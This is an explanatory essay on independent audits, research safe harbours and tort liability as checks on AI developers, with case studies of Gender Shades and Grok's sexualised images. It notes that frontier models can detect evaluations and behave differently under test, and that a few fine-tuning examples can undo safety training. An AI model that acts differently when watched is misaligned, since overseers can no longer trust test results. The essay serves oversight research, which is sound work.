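# Independent scrutiny and legal liability as checks on AI developers

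## How outside evidence and legal duties are meant to restrain AI developers

Independent scrutiny and legal liability are two ways people outside an AI company can restrain it. In independent scrutiny, outsiders test the company's systems, inspect its practices and report what they find. Legal liability requires the company to pay when its carelessness or its product injures someone. Scrutiny can give courts the evidence they need of what a system did, and the prospect of liability can give companies a reason to act on outsiders' findings.

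This section mainly concerns developers, the companies that train AI models. Deployers build products on those models or put them to use, as a bank does when it runs a customer-service bot on a rented model. Some companies do both. Much of the current debate is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models up to a year behind the best as frontier. The paper argues for outside audits of AI companies, and its lead author runs an institute that promotes them, so it is advocacy as well as analysis.

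### What the developer knows and who bears the risk

By the time a developer releases a model, its staff have seen it fail in tests and argued over which failures matter, but outsiders see only the product and whatever the company publishes. According to Brundage and colleagues, those publications rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether its results hold elsewhere, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the same problem with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies advertise the results but do not release evaluations that others could repeat. More recently, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with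 outside evaluators, though doubts persist about the science and about the evaluators' independence.

Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy. Publishing every detail of how criminals got around a developer's safeguards would help other criminals do the same. Brundage and colleagues accept this, which is partly why they want auditors who can read confidential material and publish their conclusions, in addition to companies' public disclosures.

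The information gap matters more because developers usually do not pay for all the harm they cause. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million by releasing a product now instead of after six more months of testing, but releasing early has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the gain. But some victims will never learn what caused their injury, some will fail to prove it, and some claims will exceed what the company can pay. If the company pays for a fifth of the harm on average, its expected cost is only $20 million, so releasing now leaves it $30 million better off. Society as a whole is worse off unless users gain more than $50 million from having the product early.

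In symbols, the company releases a system when *G* > *s* × *p* × *H*, where *G* is its gain, *p* is the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm, and *s* is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for. Lawsuits and fines raise *s*. Testing before release can lower *p*, or at least let people other than the developer learn what *p* is.

The developer may not know *p* either, and finding out costs money. In *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, Poggi and Strulovici (2020) model a firm in roughly this position: it starts with private information, it can pay to learn more, the law caps what it can owe, and a regulator can penalise it only once damage occurs. A rule that punished a firm only for dangers it knew about would reward it for not looking. To remove that reward, courts can also hold a firm responsible for what it should have known. The paper's opening example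 is litigation over lead paint, in which the court argued that the makers "knew or should have known" of the danger.

Good intentions are not enough to keep AI developers in check. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink in close-knit teams and to pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a product can ship on time. They also note that customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one that spends less on safety but makes the same claims.

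### The chain from access to changed conduct

*Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), written for the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes accountability as a chain. Information and access make evaluations possible, and evaluations lead to consequences such as liability, regulation and lost customers. The chain can be divided further into six links. An outsider gets access to a system, tests it, makes a written record, and publishes the record or reports it to an authority. Somebody then imposes a legal or commercial penalty, and the company changes its conduct. Goodman warns against relying on the early links alone: "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable."

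Assessors can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access they see only inputs and outputs, as any user of a public chatbot does. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access exposes the model's full internal workings, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), so an assessor can, for example, trace the internal activity that precedes a false answer. Assessors may also need documents, training data and an account of who approved what. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) records that commenters told the agency that failure to get access was one of the chief barriers to accountability. Without such access, outsiders can study only the public product, and only for as long as the company allows it. They learn nothing about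 systems that only the company's staff use.

An assessor with access still has to produce evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) implies. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for example by submitting 500 requests for help with a scam and counting the refusals. An audit assesses a system or a company against a stated claim or standard and ends in a finding, such as that a developer skipped two of the safety tests it promised in its own policy. Audits differ a good deal in how much confidence they can support. A third party is an assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer, such as a university laboratory. A consultancy that the developer picks and pays is also a third party, but its independence is open to question.

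Testing can fail even when testers have generous access, partly because outside experts are scarce. A Fortune (2026) article supporting a bill on independent verification concedes that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies that build the models. Those companies also help decide what counts as a good test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that those who make and sell AI play a key role in designing evaluations, which serve as both marketing and governance. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, cite direct evidence that frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated, and even what the evaluation is for. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

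Written records matter because AI products change quickly, and without a record, a later dispute pits one person's memory against a company's assurances. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer alters the model or the software around it. A useful record includes the version, the exact questions and the date. Much of this information is in company logs, and an outsider has no say in whether the company keeps them. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, treats missing evidence as "not neutral" when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

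Next, someone with power or a choice to make has to learn of the finding. Goodman notes that red-teamers who sign non-disclosure agreements may be unable to share what they found with the public. Brundage and colleagues favour a middle course, in which the company's board and in some cases regulators get the full report, and everyone else gets a summary. Private findings can also do good. They report that British and American government testers found problems before release, which developers then fixed. Private reporting works when the company is willing to act, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

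The penalty can be a fine, a damages award, a lost contract or a more expensive insurance policy. Without one, restraint depends on developers' promises, which have not been reliable. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers a review in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, graded no company above C+ and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The grades reflect the institute's own priorities, but readers can check whether a commitment was weakened by comparing it with the older text. Insurers could penalize reckless developers by charging them more, but according to the Fortune article, they have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risks.

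A company may pay a penalty and carry on as before, or satisfy the letter of a test while the underlying danger remains. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Liability can also restrain companies more than the public would like. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) mentions vaccines that makers withdrew from the US market because of liability risk. The effect of these checks is therefore better judged by what a company now does differently than by how many audits it has passed or fines it has paid.

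### Checks before harm and checks after it

Audits and disclosure rules can take effect before anyone is hurt. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and Illinois will require them of the largest frontier developers from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Incident reporting rules differ slightly, since a report follows one harm or near miss and is meant to prevent the next. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises the scholarly argument that rules made in advance can shape a system's design for everybody, while a lawsuit only compensates people the system has already hurt, but such rules require someone to foresee the hazard in time.

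Lawsuits come after harm, and most of those discussed here rest on tort. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. It lists the purposes of tort law as compensation, deterrence and punishment. Deterrence is the one relevant to restraining developers, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care beforehand. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that the injured person needs no contract with the defendant. For example, a pedestrian knocked down by someone else's delivery robot can sue.

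Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver looks at a phone and hits someone. Strict liability needs no proof of carelessness, so a buyer scalded by a defective kettle can recover damages even if the manufacturer took every precaution. Strict liability is best known from product liability, the set of rules on harm from defective products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts moved toward strict liability for products in the twentieth century partly because injured people had such difficulty proving what had gone wrong inside a manufacturer's business. People injured by an AI system face much the same difficulty.

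American lawsuits also give injured people a way to get information. In the stage called discovery, each side can demand testimony and documents from the other, such as a company's internal emails about a known fault. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath in depositions, according to U.S. Courts' *Discovery*. A company can refuse a researcher's request for access, but a court can order it to answer if it is a party to a lawsuit. However, discovery generally begins only after someone has been hurt, identified a likely culprit and filed a claim that survives the first attempts to dismiss it.

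*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls tort liability America's "current default governance mechanism" for frontier AI. State audit laws have begun to make that less true, but they will not replace lawsuits, and audits and lawsuits affect each other. An audit report that lists an unfixed fault can help an injured person's case, while a clean one can help the developer show that it took care. Brundage and colleagues count the latter among the benefits of auditing, but it benefits the public only if the audit was good. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

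### One dosing error, found twice

A hypothetical case shows how unevenly knowledge is spread along the chain from developer to user. A developer trains a general-purpose model, and a deployer uses it to run a health chatbot. Users ask the chatbot about methotrexate, a drug that arthritis patients take once a week and that can kill them if they mistakenly take it daily. The chatbot sometimes gives a daily schedule.

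In January, before release, the developer's staff ask the model 400 medication questions. Three of its answers give the weekly dose as a daily one. An engineer logs them in a spreadsheet as low priority. Perhaps five people, all at the developer, now know of the fault. The deployer knows only that the model scored well on a medical exam.

In March a pharmacist who studies chatbots tests the public app. When she mentions a missed dose, it gives the daily schedule in 6 of 50 attempts. Her black-box test shows that the fault exists and roughly how often her wording triggers it. She doesn't know about the spreadsheet, and she cannot tell how many patients have had the same answer or whether the fault lies in the developer's model or in the deployer's instructions to it. She writes to both companies, and from that date neither can easily claim it had no warning. Doctors, regulators and users will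 learn of the fault only if she publishes, and she may decide not to if the app's terms forbid this kind of testing.

In April the developer updates the model for unrelated reasons, which makes the fault rarer but doesn't eliminate it. The pharmacist can no longer repeat her test on the March version, so her screenshots and the two companies' logs are the only evidence of how it behaved.

In June a man with arthritis asks the chatbot about a missed dose, takes the drug every day for nine days and ends up in hospital. His doctors may well assume that he misread the label. Unless he shows them the conversation, nobody connects the injury with the chatbot, and he has never heard of the pharmacist. If he makes the connection and sues, his lawyer can demand the spreadsheet, the pharmacist's message and the logs, but may not read them until a year or more after the injury. The judge and jury, who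 can make the companies pay, are the last to learn of the January test.

An auditor with access to the developer's internal results could have shown those three answers to the deployer in January, before any patient used the app. If the pharmacist had published in March, the man's doctors might have known to ask about the chatbot, and the deployer would have had a commercial reason to switch off dosing answers. A successful lawsuit can pay his hospital bills, and it may persuade the developer to review its next internal results more carefully.

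## Testing AI products without the developer's permission

The pharmacist in the methotrexate example found the app's fault using only the public version. Researchers have tested commercial AI products this way for years, either by paying for access as ordinary customers or by collecting what a system posts in public. They choose their own questions, and the company has no say in what they publish. But they see only the released product, since deeper access usually requires a contract. The company can also close their accounts or sue them.

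### A test of face software, and a retest

The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services in the spring of 2017. The services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, classify a face in a photograph as male or female. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on existing public tests. Two existing photo collections would have been poor tests anyway, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin.

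Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled their own collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked countries with many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and the researchers treated the three lightest as one group and the three darkest as another. They could then calculate separate error rates for men and women in each group.

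The services got 6.3% to 12.1% of all the faces in the collection wrong, which a company could present as a decent result. But darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the service. The table shows the share of each group that each service got wrong in 2017, with results from a retest the following year in the last column.

| Service | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
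|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

Differences in photo quality could have produced this pattern, since some of the African portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the European ones. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the 437 South African portraits alone, which were sharp and consistent and included people of many skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors in this set were on darker-skinned women. They were more cautious about the cause, suggesting that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training photos.

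The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, without company names in the text, and published the names in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same photographs through the services again in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The three original companies had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

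The study probably deserves credit for much of this. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they announced their updates, and the biggest gains were for the group it had singled out. The comparison with companies the study had not named is weaker evidence, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017 and they may have been improving too. Still, after six months of publicity about its competitors, Amazon was far below Microsoft's level.

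The retest also found an error rate of 16.97% for darker-skinned women in IBM's software, whereas IBM reported 3.46% on its own version of the test. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Both figures can be correct, but a customer who uses every answer will see an error rate closer to 16.97%.

The companies fixed their products' performance on the task that the researchers had measured, but they may not have fixed much else. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Some of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones. In 2020 IBM left the face recognition market and Amazon paused sales to police, but this happened during nationwide protests over racism in policing,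 so it is hard to say how much the audit contributed.

### Counting the images Grok posted

A more recent case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has an account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

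To estimate how many of the images were sexual, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January and sorted them with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. CCDH applied those shares to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,338 of children. That is about 190 sexualised images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

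The random sample is large enough for the first estimate, which has a margin of sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The estimate for children depends on just 101 pictures, so even if the sorting was perfect, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors and choices in classifying the images matter more. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid intended to look sexual, so an ordinary picture of a swimmer could qualify. The person did not have to be real or to have refused consent, so 3 million is not a count of the people wronged or of the images that wronged someone.

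Two other counts make the overall scale hard to dispute. Conger and other New York Times journalists ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January by a European research group, covered more than 20,000 images. The group found people in minimal attire in 53% of them, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. If each image showed one person, about 43% of the images showed an apparent woman in minimal attire, which is close to the newspaper's figure.

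AI Forensics also reported that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, four times CCDH's 0.5%. The two figures measure different things because AI Forensics included clothed children and 18-year-olds. It also relied on a Google model to guess ages.

Governments had begun to act before CCDH and the newspaper published their estimates on 22 January. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) reported on 6 January that Britain's top technology official had demanded urgent action from X and that the European Union's executive had denounced Grok. On 8 January, X limited image-making on the network to paying users. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations by then, and SpaceDaily's *Musk's Grok created three million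 sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that several countries banned Grok.

The CCDH count therefore did not prompt the official response, which followed complaints from victims and a public outcry on X. AI Forensics' study came out before X's first restriction, but it was one of many sources of pressure. The January counts showed the scale of the problem. Until then X could have described it as a few ugly screenshots, and an investigator needs better evidence than that to judge how serious a breach was. *Gender Shades* did more to start the process it influenced, because a person whom a face service misjudged had no way to know that it failed one group far more often than another.

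The researchers could count these images only because Grok posted them in public. Conger and colleagues note that X's restrictions did not extend to Grok's separate app and website, which still let users make sexual images in private. Nobody outside the company can randomly sample those images. The same is true of almost everything people do with chatbots, so outsiders can usually show that a system can cause some harm but not how often it does.

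### Account bans, hacking law and copyright

The most common penalty for uninvited testing is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that their terms of service forbid testing for most sensitive flaws. To find out whether a chatbot will write hate speech, for example, a researcher has to ask it for some, which the terms prohibit. The paper reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney's terms warned users who knowingly infringed copyright at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." An artist who showed that its image generator had what he called a visual plagiarism problem repeatedly lost his account without warning or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars.

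An academic who loses an account may also lose the means to do unrelated work. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who choose tamer subjects for this reason, or share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal talks among themselves and their colleagues, and they admit that it leaves out anyone too worried to start such research. Platforms can also obstruct research without suing anyone. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, head of technology research at the German research and campaigning group AlgorithmWatch, reports that X blocked the group's study of sexualised images on the platform.

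American researchers have also had to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. It covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have, and it allows both prosecutions and civil suits. If breaking a website's terms counted as exceeding authorisation, a researcher could be prosecuted or sued for giving a false name or asking a question the terms forbid.

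Two rulings have made that reading much harder to defend. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test job sites for discrimination by opening fake accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal court in Washington held that breaking such terms would not be a crime under the Act. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he had permission to use. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

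A researcher who types awkward questions into her own account therefore has a fairly good defence. Her position is weaker if she gets round a technical barrier, or opens a new account after the company has banned her. The Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. Longpre and colleagues say the legal analysis is complicated for attacks that trick a model into misbehaving. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still bring civil suits. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by arguing that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

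Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and security researchers have won one. In 2023 a petitioner asked for a similar exemption for research into bias in generative AI. The Librarian refused in October 2024. The Copyright Office was sympathetic to the research, but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, through measures such as account bans. An exemption from section 1201, it concluded, would not remove those obstacles. Researchers can ask again in the next round, due to end in 2027.

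Even when a researcher has committed no crime, a company can sue for breach of contract, because anyone who opens an account agrees to its terms. X sued CCDH in 2023 over the group's earlier research into hate speech on the network. It claimed that CCDH had broken its terms by scraping (collecting posts automatically) and accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University and several civil liberties groups told the court that companies should not be able to use contract claims to punish criticism or recover purely reputational losses. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

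X appealed, and the appeal was still pending in January 2026, when CCDH published its Grok count. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, the appeal judges seemed sceptical of X at the hearing. One questioned its claim for contract damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. The dismissal stands unless the appeal court overturns it. A win for CCDH would help other researchers, though few of them could afford to defend a lawsuit for years. Laws that protect company staff who report risks do little for these researchers because they don't work for the company.

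### What a safe harbour would promise

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers remove most of these threats by publishing a research safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers who follow set rules. Software companies have long made such promises to people who look for security holes. The proposal extends them to any unwanted behaviour of an AI system, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids users from eliciting. It has a legal part and a technical part.

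In the legal part, the company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research within its rules for reporting flaws. Four more specific promises support this one:

- The company will bring no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting round its technical protections.
- It will treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws, which takes away the basis for a hacking claim.
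- It waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for the purpose of that research. The same person cannot rely on the waiver to run a spam business.
- If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

These promises would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account, so there is also a technical part. In it, the company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It will not restrict a study because the results might be against its interests. It will also run an access programme in which independent reviewers judge proposals openly and promptly, let anyone whose account it restricts appeal, and reinstate researchers it has penalised by mistake. "All reasonable efforts" is a weaker promise than the flat commitment not to sue, presumably because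 automatic filters close accounts and will sometimes close the wrong ones.

In return, researchers must test only the systems that the company has placed in scope. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law. They must not invade people's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. If a flaw exposes someone else's data, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

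The 90-day period comes from software security, where it gives a company time to repair a hole before criminals learn of it. It suits some AI flaws better than others. Waiting makes sense for a new way of getting round a model's safeguards, because attackers could exploit it. With the chatbot that gave daily dosing instructions for a weekly drug, there was no attacker to worry about, and secrecy would mostly have kept patients and doctors from protecting themselves. The proposal lets the parties agree the period in advance, so they could set a shorter one for dangers like this.

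No company can promise testers immunity from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to knowingly generate certain images, whatever the reason, so someone testing whether an image model will produce sexual pictures of children could commit an offence if it does. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments give clear guidance on such testing and, where appropriate, write protection for testers into law.

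### Who judges good faith

A safe harbour gives a researcher little protection if the company can decide afterwards that she did not deserve it. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that discretion the most important condition in the legal part of their proposal. If the company sued anyway, the researcher would have to justify her conduct to a court, which would compare it with the published rules.

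Courts are too slow to deal with account bans, so there needs to be another way to decide which researchers should keep their access. One option is for universities, nonprofits or a public body to vet researchers in advance. The developer would give each organisation its own access keys, and the organisation would be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The other option is to let researchers appeal suspensions under published criteria, preferably to an outside reviewer.

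Both options have gaps. Longpre and colleagues warn that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. University vetting would also do little for people such as the Midjourney artist, who have no institution to vouch for them. Anyone can appeal, but the researcher has to wait, and the company may have changed the model by the time she regains access.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would protect people according to what they do, judged after the fact, and would cover only those who obey the law and the reporting rules. This is their reply to the objection that bad actors would claim it too. Anyone whom a company caught asking a model for phishing emails could say that he was testing its safeguards, but he would not be protected if he had sent the emails to victims or had never reported the flaw. They add that the present rules mainly deter honest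 people, because criminals do not care about terms of service.

This answer is convincing for lawsuits but less so for bans. By the time a case reaches a judge, it's usually clear whether the defendant was doing research or committing a crime. When a filter flags 300 requests for phishing emails, that evidence doesn't exist yet, and the company has to risk either interrupting a researcher or letting a criminal continue. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling the two apart without notable cost is the main difficulty. Vetting researchers in advance helps most here. For people who haven't been vetted, a quick suspension followed by a quick and fair appeal is probably the best a company can do, at least where the material is dangerous.

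### Shared flaw reports, and how far companies have gone

Even a researcher with full protection has to get her finding to the people who can act on it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group that included software security specialists, found that methods for reporting AI flaws lagged far behind those for ordinary software. It recommends that researchers use a standard flaw report, which would let a company reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. It also recommends that developers run reporting programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include safe harbours, and that the field build shared infrastructure to pass each report on to everyone the flaw may affect.

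The third recommendation deals with a problem that a safe harbour at a single company cannot solve. Different companies' models often share weaknesses, so a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on several others. Many deployers may also have built products on the same faulty model. In the methotrexate example, the pharmacist wrote to one deployer and one developer. Other health apps using that model would have kept giving the same wrong answer, and she had no way of knowing which apps they were. A shared reporting system could have reached them. It would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws that would be useful to attackers, so whoever ran it would need good security and firm rules about who sees a report first.

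Developers have been slow to protect independent testing. In July 2023 several leading developers promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for safe harbours. By then OpenAI had seen a draft of the proposal and widened its policy to cover "academic model safety research", though the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that the scope remained ambiguous. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests and deliberate attacks on its system if researchers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic protected only traditional security research, such as work on account break-ins.

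In February 2025 Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven developers in the review offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI's and Cohere's terms are the clearest examples of adoption, but each includes only some of the promises. Companies can change these policies at any time, so anyone planning a test in late 2026 should read the current version first and save a dated copy.

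## How much access an audit needs

A safe harbour would let the pharmacist keep testing the methotrexate chatbot, but she would still see only its answers. To learn how the model produces them, or what its developer knew about them, she would need access that only the developer can give. Developers are reluctant to give it, partly to protect trade secrets, so it matters how much each additional kind of access improves an audit.

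### What each kind of access lets an auditor do

Black-box queries work well for finding common faults, such as the chatbot's wrong dosing schedule, but often miss rare ones. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor has to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers can make queries more informative without exposing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting evaluators query a version without safety training or with its filters switched off. This helps them tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or merely refuses.

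Access to word probabilities makes rare faults easier to find. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and the software picks each one according to the model's probabilities. Suppose the chatbot's answer has reached "take one tablet every". An ordinary user sees only the next word, which is almost always the correct one, "week". An auditor who can read the probabilities may see 99.99% for "week" and 0.01% for the wrong word, "day". She has then found in one query a fault that could otherwise take tens of thousands to find. The same mistake can come in many wordings, so she would have to check several, but she would still need far fewer queries.

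An auditor with deeper access can inspect a language model's activations. The model processes text in dozens of layers, and its activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The auditor can, for example, compare the activations for many true and false statements and train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. Full white-box access also lets her compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or activations would change the output. Software can use gradients to search for an input that makes the model fail, which is often much more efficient than guessing.

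An auditor who can fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on her own examples, can check whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test may therefore still be dangerous if customers can fine-tune it or somebody steals it. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues count a basic form of it as grey-box, so an audit report should list what the auditor could do and not rely on the label.

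Casper and colleagues use the term outside-the-box access for access to training data and internal documents, as distinct from the model itself. An auditor can search the training data to check whether the model has already seen the test questions, or whether the developer trained it on illegal material. Researchers have found child abuse images in widely used datasets this way. Internal documents show what the developer tested and how it responded to the results. In the methotrexate example, even complete access to the model's weights would not have revealed the January spreadsheet. The spreadsheet could matter more than anything inside the model to a court deciding whether the developer took reasonable care.

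### The argument that queries are not enough

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of leading models were almost entirely black-box. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing of inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

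Their main objection to black-box testing is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A test can prove that a fault exists by producing an example, but it cannot prove that there are none, and its result depends heavily on which questions the auditor thought of. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't study the parts of a product separately, so she may not know whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

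In one example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor tests for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear, by checking whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With queries, she can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but a few hundred matching pairs don't show how it would answer on other subjects. With access to the model's activations, she can train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If the probe fails, the model probably has no internal representation of the user's politics and so cannot adapt to them. That would be stronger evidence than any number of matching answers, though a better probe might find what the first one missed. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

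In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defended black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. They pointed out that it works on any kind of system, carries less risk for the company, and shows how the system actually behaves. The two papers' positions are compatible, because a minimum may still be too little for a rigorous audit. Neither paper measured how much an audit improves as access deepens.

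### Access, queries and computing power compared

Cen later worked on such a measurement in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The researchers simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that they trained to carry out an audit task. They varied how much of the model the probe could read, how many queries it got, and how large the probe was (a stand-in for the auditor's computing power). Access began with the model's final answer, then added its raw score or word probabilities, and then its internal ("hidden") layers one by one, starting from the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times on three tasks where they knew the right answer.

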